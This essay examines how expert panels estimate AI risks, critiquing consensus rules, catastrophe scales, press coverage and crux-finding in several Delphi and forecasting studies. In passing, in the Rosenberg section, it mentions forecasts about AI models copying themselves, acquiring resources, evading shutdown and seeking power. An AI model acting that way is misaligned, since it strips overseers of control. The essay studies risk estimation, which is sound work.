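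Suppose 50 panelists rate how vulnerable hospitals are to cyberattacks. Two answer 2, six answer 3, 28 answer 4 and 14 answer 5. The median is 4. Forty-eight of the 50 answers (96 percent) are within one point of the median, which passes the first test. But only 28 (56 percent) equal the median, so the panel fails the second test and has no consensus.

The paper is inconsistent about the second test, however. The supplement puts the bar at 50 percent, and the passage that presents the results mentions only the first test. Some Delphi studies use another kind of rule, for example that 80 percent of answers in two adjacent steps make a "high consensus". The same 50 answers give these verdicts:

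| Rule | Result for the 50 answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median, and more than 60% on it (methods section) | 96% and 56% | No consensus |
| 90% within one point, and more than 50% on it (supplement) | 96% and 56% | Consensus |
| 90% within one point (results section) | 96% | Consensus |
| 80% in two adjacent steps | 84% at 4 or 5 | High consensus |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so a reader who sees the word "consensus" needs to know what rule defined it and whether the researchers fixed that rule before they saw the answers. Here it would also help to know which version of the rule the researchers used to mark consensus in the charts, since the captions give only the first test.

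The version of the consensus rule affects how to interpret one of the study's findings. The panel reached consensus 81 percent of the time when the median vulnerability rating was 5, but only 14 percent of the time when it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The researchers conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about moderate cases. Under the second test, part of this contrast would be automatic. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel answered 5, which is already at or near the threshold for consensus. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee similar agreement, because answers can fall on either side. Under the first test alone, the contrast is more impressive, because only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, while answers of 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of a median of 3.

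Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus threshold to the severity estimates. They reasoned that a rule made for single ratings does not suit answers spread over five levels, and reported averages instead. They therefore did not test for consensus on the chances of catastrophe, the estimates that drew the most attention. They report that experts "diverge sharply" on these chances.

### Learning or conformity

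Even a strict threshold measures only how close the final answers are. If most of a panel answers 4 and a few people move from 2 to 4 after reading the feedback, the final histogram looks the same whether they corrected a mistake or were persuaded to give up the right answer.

In the original RAND experiment, described in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire they ran from 167 to 360. Some of this convergence was probably learning, since the experts had received information along the way that their colleagues considered relevant. But Dalkey and Helmer conceded that they had to some extent led the panel by selecting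 that information. Nobody ever found out the right answer, so the final estimates can't be checked against it.

Harold Sackman, also of RAND, thought most of this convergence was worthless. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he accused Delphi researchers of writing vague questions, accepting snap answers, and using anonymity to let experts avoid accountability. He thought the feedback pushed people toward the middle and wore down dissenters until they gave in or left. He recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it worked. Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies had been poor, but that it was a mistake to condemn a method for its bad applications. That is true, but researchers still have to show that each new study avoided these faults.

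Experiments have since supported both sides to some degree. The best evidence for conformity comes from studies in which researchers gave panelists false feedback. In a Delphi on teacher education around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant used such feedback to make an unpopular proposal look popular, and its rating rose to well above average. Because the feedback was false, the panelists cannot have been learning from their colleagues' true opinions.

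The best evidence for learning comes from questions with known answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had not exchanged views in twelve of the studies that compared them, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These counts give small and large studies equal weight. Many of the experiments also used students and almanac questions, as Dalkey's had, and students trying to recall a country's population may take advice more readily than professors with published positions on AI risk.

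One explanation for why accuracy improves as answers converge is that the people who know most tend to keep their answers while others change theirs, which shifts the group's average toward the better-informed members. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that the people who were most accurate at first changed their answers less. They also found that people who received reasons changed their minds less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. Fergus Bolger and George Wright concluded in *Improving the Delphi process* (2011) that researchers should design the feedback so that people respond to the quality of an argument rather than the size of the majority behind it.

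The MIT and Queensland panelists received both kinds of feedback, histograms that showed the majority view and comments that gave reasons. A first step in finding out which influenced them would be to measure how many ratings changed and in which direction. Saeri and colleagues do not report this in the text of the paper or its supplement. The study's data are public, so if the files keep the rounds separate, another researcher could count how many panelists moved toward the median and how many moved away, and check whether those who wrote comments behaved differently from those who did not.

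Some of the published comments appear to show panelists learning. One panelist raised their rating of education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI agents, after colleagues' comments prompted them to think about how many tutoring, grading and proctoring tools schools now use and how much schools vary in technical skill. Another raised their estimates for competitive dynamics, reasoning that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety.

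Other panelists resisted the group. One wrote that every actor is at least highly vulnerable to false information, whatever the consensus. Another thought colleagues' low ratings for overreliance on AI underestimated the risk, and raised several of their own ratings. But the researchers chose three to five comments per risk, partly for clarity and distinct reasoning, so a panelist who moved a rating from 3 to 4 without explanation, because most people had said 4, would not appear among them.

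Dropout can create a consensus even if nobody changes an answer. The 50 ratings of hospitals above failed the stricter rule because only 28 of them, or 56 percent, were on the median. If both people who answered 2 and three of those who answered 3 got tired of being in the minority and skipped the last round, 45 people would remain. The panel would then pass, because all 45 ratings would be within one point of the median and 28, or 62 percent, would be exactly on it.

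A tenth of the panel left in that example, while in the MIT and Queensland study 58 people, about a fifth, did not complete all three rounds. That is a modest loss for such a long questionnaire, and many of them were probably busy. For each risk, the reported number of raters matches the number of panelists, out of all 272, who claimed expertise in it. This suggests that the totals may include answers from people who left early. If so, dropout did less damage than in the example. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether dropout did any damage, but the paper does not include this comparison.

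### What a 10 percent chance of catastrophe means

The study's most quoted result, that experts see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 risks, is easy to misread in several ways.

A figure such as 21.5 percent is an average of beliefs, and few panelists may hold it. Ten experts average 21.5 percent if they all give that figure, but also if eight put the chance at 5 percent and two put it at 87.5 percent, in which case the typical expert thinks catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that their panelists were risk specialists without a record as forecasters. The comments give an idea of the range of views, with one panelist putting the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent and another more than 99.999 percent sure that the risk to the welfare of AI systems themselves would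 not materialize.

The 18 figures also don't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the researchers never asked how likely it is that at least one will happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. But the risks overlap. An AI that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon falls under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between developers could have put that AI on the market. If all the catastrophes came from the same few events, the overall chance might be little higher than the largest single figure. The panel's answers are compatible with anything in between. Different people also rated each risk, so the figures don't represent the beliefs of a single group.

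They are also conditional on business as usual, which assumes that nobody adds any measures against AI risks until 2030. California's SB 53 came into force two months after the last round, so that assumption no longer holds, though perhaps the difference is small.

The word "catastrophic" causes the greatest difficulty. On the study's scale, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, if it costs at least $100 billion, or if it does comparable damage in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy. These are very different amounts of harm. When American regulators weigh safety measures against their cost, they use the value of a statistical life, an estimate of what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, added up until the reductions amount to one death avoided. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million for 2023. The points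 at which the scale's three upper levels begin then compare as follows:

| Level | Deaths at which it begins | Financial loss at which it begins | Those deaths valued at $13.2 million each | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $13.2 million | 13 to 1 |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1.32 billion | 13 to 1 |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $13.2 trillion | 132 to 1 |

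By this measure, a loss of $100 billion corresponds to about 7,600 deaths, which would count as severe on the scale if they were actual deaths. The choice of value does not explain the gap, since even at a tenth of the official figure, a million deaths would be valued at thirteen times the financial threshold. Individual hurricanes have also exceeded that threshold. Katrina and Harvey each did about $125 billion of damage, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

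Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas of harm. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion but raised it after six experts tried out the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, because "severe" still ends at $10 billion. One panelist asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

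Some panelists reached $100 billion by adding up everyday losses. One noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where AI makes society much better off. In several comments, panelists treat $20 billion a year as the threshold, presumably because five such years make $100 billion, and say that fraud using AI has already passed it. The published scale allows this reading, which makes a catastrophe from fraud almost certain. A panelist who pictured a single event that killed a million people might have put the probability at a fraction of a percent. The panel's average combines both kinds of estimate in unknown proportions.

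These problems affect the study's comparisons between risks less than its absolute figures, because everyone used the same scale for every risk. The comparisons are still affected, because a risk that mainly costs money, such as unemployment, can qualify as "catastrophic" more easily than one that mainly kills. This may partly explain why inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

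### What others made of the results

*International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release from MIT's business school, kept some of the qualifications, including a warning not to combine the figures for separate risks into one. It also quoted Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, who said that in nuclear power or aviation "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable" and called the findings a call to arms. His comparison holds for a million deaths even if the panel was badly wrong, because a 1 percent chance in five years would still alarm any nuclear regulator. It does not work for $100 billion of accumulated fraud, though, since societies routinely tolerate losses of that kind.

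*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham's article for business readers on the school's website, quoted Peter Slattery of the research team as saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." But the article slightly changed the definition of catastrophic outcomes, describing them as harms that include "the potential for" more than a million deaths, whereas on the study's scale the deaths have to occur.

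That phrase reappeared in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which made further errors. According to its headline, one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's figure was an average probability of 21.5 percent for a catastrophe resulting from such capabilities, not for their development. An average probability doesn't measure how many scientists hold a view. If every panelist had answered 21.5 percent, all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible. In its opening sentence, the article reported the same figure as a 20 percent chance that AI as a whole does something catastrophic, a question the panelists were never asked. It also listed the five risks with the highest expected severity as the experts' "top five concerns", although the panelists had answered a separate question about their concerns,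 which produced a different list.

TechTarget, a trade publication for the computer industry, wrote that the study "puts hard numbers" behind old warnings. Those numbers are very soft, because they are averages of beliefs about a scale with a gap in it. The article made better use of the study's breadth, noting that governments respond quickly to AI risks that look like familiar security threats, whereas the panel also worried about concentrated power and competitive pressure. TechTarget quoted Andrew Gamino-Cheong, the co-founder of an AI governance company, to confirm that the people most vulnerable to AI risks are the least responsible for them. It described him as a participant in the study, but he is also one of its 188 authors, since the researchers offered authorship to panelists, so the quotation is not an outside opinion.

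*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful use of the results so far, and it leaves out the catastrophe figures. It compares the panel's ratings of 14 economic sectors with the attention those sectors receive in 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI. A sector's score for each risk is its vulnerability rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, a sector rated 5, which converts to 1, scores 0.8 if a fifth of those documents mention it. A second version also takes account of how much detail the documents give.

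Finance had the largest mismatch between vulnerability and mentions. The panel's median vulnerability rating for it was 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad category of risk mention it. Once Hung and colleagues took detail into account, finance and health care had the largest mismatches. This is a reasonable use of a Delphi study because the vulnerability ratings, unlike the estimates of the chances of catastrophe, faced a consensus test, and a ranking of sectors does not depend on anyone's estimate being exactly right.

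The comparison is only a starting point for inquiry, as Hung and colleagues say. Their documents deal specifically with AI and leave out the general banking and medical law that probably contains most of the rules for banks and hospitals. A language model classified the documents, and a bill that never passed counts as much as an executive order. The scores also average squared differences, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating suggests looks as mismatched as one that gets less.

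As one of their main examples, Hung and colleagues report that only 20 percent of the documents on fraud and scams mention finance. However, their appendix swaps the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons, so the 20 percent may be for the wrong risk.

The agreement about finance also comes from people who claimed expertise in particular risks, not in finance. Panelists rated the risks they said they knew about, then judged the effects of each on all 14 sectors, from banking to hotels. Someone who studies why AI systems are hard to interpret may know little about how a bank checks its models. The second paper is not an independent endorsement of the first, since Slattery, Saeri and Thompson co-wrote both.

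## Delphi studies designed to map disagreement

Saeri and colleagues tested whether their panel agreed on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them. Turoff thought that studies of what a government should do shouldn't look for agreement, so he designed the Policy Delphi to map disagreement instead. He first published this argument in a 1970 article.

Estimates of costs and effects cannot settle a policy question. In Turoff's view, an analyst who recommends a policy such as compulsory offline backups for hospitals therefore becomes one more advocate, arguing for efficiency and competing with advocates for other interests. Turoff also assumed that a study's sponsors want to make the decision themselves, and wrote that some may even ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

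Policy disputes are often partly factual. Two panelists may both oppose compulsory backups, one because she thinks backups fail in practice and the other because his company would have to pay for them. Good test results could change her mind but not his. Turoff thought a Policy Delphi could show how acceptable an option is only if it also showed whether people disagree because they lack information or because their interests differ.

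### Recruitment, questions and feedback

Early Delphi studies mostly put technical questions to experts of one kind. For a Policy Delphi, Turoff wanted ten to fifty informed people who together represent every side of the issue. Such people will not spend their time educating the researchers, so he advised spending a month or more on the first questionnaire. He also advised having at least two people run the study, ideally including one who knows the subject but is not committed to a position.

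Panelists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for how confident they are that it is true. An argument's two ratings can differ, since a panelist may think a false argument is important because many people believe it. Turoff defined every step of these scales. "Definitely feasible", for example, means that an option needs no further research and faces no political obstacles. He left out the neutral step because a neutral answer gives little information in a policy debate, but he always let panelists answer "no judgment".

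Turoff wanted researchers to find the options that split the panel and ask everyone for more comments on them, whereas RAND had asked only the outliers for reasons. The full procedure has six phases: state the issue, list the options, take initial positions, collect the reasons for disagreement, have the panel evaluate those reasons, and reconsider the options. This would take five rounds, but Turoff reduced it to three by drafting the obvious options in advance and asking for reasons from the start.

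Turoff recommended finding splits between groups with a measure by Jerry Schneider, who had used a Policy Delphi in regional planning. Researchers take each group's average rating of an option and add up the differences between every pair of groups. Suppose security engineers, nurses and managers give compulsory backups average ratings of 4, 3 and 1.5 on a four-step scale. The differences are 1, 2.5 and 1.5, so the option scores 5. The measure misses splits within groups. If half of each group answers 4 and the other half answers 1, all three averages are 2.5 and the score is zero, so researchers also need to look at the full spread of answers.

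### What European experts wanted and expected

Ojanen and colleagues ran their Policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024, when the European Union was still working out how to apply its AI Act. Their 29 panelists were mostly academics, think-tank staff or EU officials. Of these panelists, 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 the second and 12 both.

The first questionnaire contained eight statements to rate for probability and desirability. On balance the panelists wanted six of the eight to come true:

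| Statement | Mean desirability (1 to 5) | Mean probability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to participate, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems form a core part of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
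| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the columns a "desirability-probability gap". They conclude that experts strongly support citizen participation and global governance but consider them the most improbable options. The ratings support a weaker claim. The median answer on whether the EU would set up new ways to participate was 3, the neutral step, so the typical panelist was unsure rather than pessimistic. The panel thought severe restrictions on large models were even less likely, and rated them the least desirable of the six options. The statement about participation also had no deadline and did not specify how much participation would count. Two panelists who expected the same future could therefore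 have given very different answers, if one counted a single small citizen panel as participation and the other counted only real power for citizens.

Citizen participation then came last when panelists had to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts prefer technical levers when forced to choose, perhaps because they doubt that participation is feasible. Twenty-one people gave 1 to the most important aspect and 5 to the least, so a low total means high priority:

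| Aspect of AI governance | Total of 21 rankings | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 59 | 4 |
| Access to computing power and use of data | 63 | 2 |
| Safety of advanced models | 63 | 0 |
| Concentration of power | 64 | 2 |
| Citizen participation | 66 | 3 |

Citizen participation is last by two points. If one person had moved it from fifth place to third, it would have tied with or overtaken concentration of power. If all 21 people had ordered the list at random, the totals would have been at least this uneven about 97 percent of the time (Friedman test, p ≈ 0.97). The ranking is therefore no evidence that the panel as a whole put citizen participation last or transparency first.

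In the last column, an interquartile range of 4 on a five-place ranking means that about a quarter of the panel ranked transparency first and about a quarter ranked it last. Opinions on citizen participation were nearly as spread out, while at least half the panel ranked the safety of advanced models exactly third. Some of the spread may be a mistake, because another question in the survey used 5 for "very important" and a few panelists may have ranked backwards. Panelists complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the researchers dropped them from the second round. But if the split was real, Turoff would have gone back to the panel to ask for reasons.

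Participation ranked near the top in a different question in the same round, which asked panelists to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies. Ten chose the lack of ways for citizens and civil society to participate, which came second once the researchers gave more points to higher-ranked choices. The two results are compatible, because someone can think transparency matters more than participation and also think that the AI Act already does a good deal for transparency and very little for participation.

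In their comments, panelists worried about tokenism and wanted citizen participation reserved for decisions where it would make a difference. One panelist thought it more important to create governance mechanisms that citizens' views could feed into. In the second round, panelists suggested citizens' assemblies on national AI plans, and public oversight of how the EU applies the AI Act.

The panel was more united about enforcement. When asked what would keep the EU's rules up to date as AI changes, 84 percent rated sufficient resources for the authorities as important. Sixty-one percent said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI, and 50 percent said so of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they must comply fully. EU lawmakers have relied on both the definition and the sandboxes to make the law last.

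The panel also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, by 80 percent, but only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. It is a bigger problem in a Policy Delphi than in an ordinary survey, because a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the best case for each option, and almost nobody was there to argue for self-regulation.

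### A panel that would not converge

*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports a Delphi study that sought agreement but ended up mapping disagreement. The study was part of an EU project called SHERPA. Its first round asked experts open questions, such as which three ethical or human rights issues were most important and how they could be better addressed. After three rounds, the panel agreed to some extent on the main concerns but very little on what to do about them. The most popular remedies were education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice, none of which is specific to AI, and the panel did not place regulation among the most promising options.

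Citizens' juries, in which a small group of citizens hears evidence and gives a verdict, were among the least supported remedies, according to Ojanen and colleagues. This does not necessarily contradict the later panel's enthusiasm for participation, because the questions differed. Stahl and colleagues asked which measures to prioritize. The mean of 4.14 comes from asking whether participation is desirable, and panelists could call it desirable without giving up anything else. A citizens' jury is also a specific mechanism, whereas panelists could interpret "new participatory mechanisms" as whichever ones they preferred.

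The date may matter too. Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) had written up all three rounds by October 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before ChatGPT. The panels also differed about regulation, which the later one strongly favored. Experts' views of government action in general may have changed, or the researchers may have recruited different kinds of people. Both panels were small and they were asked different questions, so it is impossible to tell why they differed.

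Stahl and colleagues thought the lack of consensus reflected a deep ambiguity about what AI is, and recommended rethinking how people frame AI ethics. A simpler explanation is that people who agree about a problem often disagree about remedies, because remedies have drawbacks that somebody has to bear. Olaf Helmer, one of the inventors of Delphi, would not have considered the result a failure. The Institute for the Future quotes him as writing that when a panel splits into two positions, the method can still "help to clarify the issue even in the absence of a group consensus". It can do so only if researchers report the reasoning behind each position as carefully as they would report an agreement.

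### One Delphi or two surveys

Ojanen and colleagues let seven new people join for the second round and shared only the general findings of the first. They argue that both choices suit a Policy Delphi, and that the newcomers had no first-round answers to refine.

Admitting newcomers did little harm, since a newcomer who had read the first-round arguments could have rated them as well as anyone else. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic differences between the answers of the seven new and twelve returning panelists, although with so few people they could have noticed only large ones.

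Withholding the full results was a bigger loss. Even Linstone and Turoff's very loose description of Delphi includes some opportunity for people to revise their views, but panelists in this study had none because the second questionnaire asked new questions. They also never rated one another's arguments, which is the fifth of Turoff's six phases and the one most useful to a decision-maker. It would therefore be more accurate to call the study two linked surveys with unusually rich comments. The researchers withheld the full results because the first round produced more text than they could feed back. But they could, for example, have returned a dozen arguments about citizen participation and asked how important and how convincing each one was. The answers would have shown whether the doubters objected to participation itself or only to doing it badly.

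The label "consensus" can also hide a split between panelists. Ojanen and colleagues used the rule that consensus is high when at least 80 percent of answers fall in two neighboring steps of the scale. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large models, nine of the 22 panelists answered "unlikely" and nine "neutral". The paper reports this as a high consensus of 82 percent on "neutral to unlikely".

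This should not count as consensus on a forecast, because only ten of the 22 panelists thought the restrictions unlikely or very unlikely, and nine chose the neutral answer. Ojanen and colleagues illustrate their rule with answers of 1 or 2, which lie on the same side of the scale, and the rule makes sense for such pairs. But when a pair includes the neutral answer, the rule counts uncertainty as agreement. That probably partly explains why they saw more "consensus or at least neutrality" than they had anticipated. Turoff recommended leaving out the neutral step, which would have required those nine panelists to take a side or admit that they had no judgment.

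### Looking for the question that divides people

A good Policy Delphi shows where people disagree and why, but not what would change their minds. Adversarial collaboration is meant to find that out. People who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and they agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Disagreements are easiest to study when researchers can collect the relevant evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) tested three hypotheses about how political ideology relates to people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence, using two studies with 6,181 participants in total. Nobody can run a study like that on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used forecasts instead in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They asked people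 who disagreed about this danger to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

The researchers, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 22 people. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the researchers expected them to answer above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

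The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and proposed cruxes. This process produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

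Hardly anyone changed sides. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI rather than the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began.

The search for cruxes did not get much further, and some arithmetic shows why good ones are rare. Suppose a concerned researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, a gap of 24 points. Both think there is a 20 percent chance that testers will find a dangerous ability in an AI model by 2030. If testers find it, the concerned researcher's estimate would rise to 45 percent and the skeptic's to 3 percent. If they don't, the estimates would fall to 20 percent and 0.5 percent.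 These figures are consistent because each person's two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to that person's current estimate. The gap would grow to 42 points if testers find the ability and shrink to 19.5 points if they don't, so on average it would still be 24 points.

This is true of any crux that both people consider equally likely, as long as the concerned researcher's estimate stays higher whatever happens. The gap usually narrows on average only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose the concerned researcher thinks it 80 percent likely that testers will find the ability, and would move their estimate to 29 percent if the testers do and 9 percent if they don't. The skeptic thinks it only 10 percent likely, and would move to 5.5 percent if they do and 0.5 percent if they don't. The gap then shrinks either way, slightly to 23.5 points if the testers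 find the ability and sharply to 8.5 if they don't.

The participants' best crux of this kind was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each skeptic with each concerned participant and calculated that, for the median pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. The two groups were also mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in making AI systems safe, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

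### Why the two groups disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was a poor explanation, because both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Different expectations for the years up to 2030 also explained little, as the weak cruxes show.

Different expectations for the longer term explained more of the disagreement. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The skeptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, at 30 percent, against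 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. These long-range answers are the least reliable in the study, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years and two people can both answer 30 percent while picturing different disasters.

The groups also started from different general views of the world, and no AI test in 2030 will settle which is the better starting point. The skeptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

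The study is weaker evidence that debate fails to change minds. The researchers chose the skeptics partly because they still gave low estimates after a tournament that rewarded participants for persuading one another, so anyone the arguments had already convinced was ineligible. All 22 people took part in the debates, so there was no comparison group to show how much opinions would have changed over those two eventful months without them.

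Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations, even where the two sides can gather data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) describes a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Several of these scholars had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

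*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the study of AI risk for measuring how much of the disagreement its cruxes explain, but complains that readers cannot use them to improve their own understanding of the world. The complaint is fair to the list of cruxes, because a reader who learns that one test result would close 5 percent of a gap still doesn't know which side is right. It is less fair to the whole report, which quotes participants' reasons at length. A Policy Delphi would have asked the other side to rate those reasons.

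The groups may also have disagreed less about policy than about probability. Many skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity will die just as they would to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. A Policy Delphi with the same 22 people could show how many of the others agree.

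## How expert judgments become risk probabilities

The skeptics and the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Each person's estimate combined dozens of guesses about technology and politics, and readers couldn't tell from the estimate alone which guess had raised or lowered it. Some researchers therefore describe one route to one harm, split it into steps, ask experts about each step, and calculate the overall risk from the answers.

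### Splitting a harm into steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. It calculates the expected damage in a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

Suppose 20 gangs each attack hospitals 15 times a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 15 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $30 million a year. If AI agents let each gang make 30 attempts a year and raise the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage triples to $90 million. Researchers call such an increase "uplift". From these separate estimates, a regulator can see that the extra attempts contribute more to the uplift than the higher success rate does. The regulator couldn't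 learn this from an expert's overall judgment that the threat had tripled.

The researchers can split the chance of success further. If an attack takes several steps, they multiply the chances of completing each step. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing one step, with chances of 30 and 20 percent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

Numbers also make it easier to set limits and notice mistakes. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No regulator could enforce a rule that such failures must be "very unlikely". And if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks but recorded damage stays flat, the researchers know to look for an error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

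Lawmakers have started to ask for such estimates without saying how to produce them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

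Splitting a harm into steps has drawbacks, though. An expert who estimates how often gangs get into hospital networks can draw on known break-ins, whatever methods the gangs used. If researchers split that step into specific methods, the estimate leaves out any they didn't think of. Two experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate neighboring steps, so the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

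### The IDEA protocol

Many of these steps have no usable data, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Murray and colleagues do this with the IDEA protocol, which grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. Experts may consult any source and any person except the other panelists.
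2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again, privately.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

The discussion makes this a modified Delphi study. Panelists use the discussion to share evidence and find out when they have understood a question differently, not to reach agreement.

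In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the mean was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one whose estimate had been so high, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

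This shows the value of discussion, but also of the median. All but one of the first answers were 0.5 or less, so the median was too, and an analyst who used it would have been close to the truth before the discussion. Discussion helps more than a median when several people share a misunderstanding.

Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. They also cite tests of the protocol in which discussion made answers more accurate. The tests took place in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Several of these researchers developed the protocol and ran the tests, so the evidence is not independent.

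### Four numbers for each answer

People who give a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow. In a dissertation on this bias, Haran cites research in which people's 90 percent confidence ranges typically contained the right answer only about half the time. In a risk model, this overconfidence would make the final estimate look much more certain than it should.

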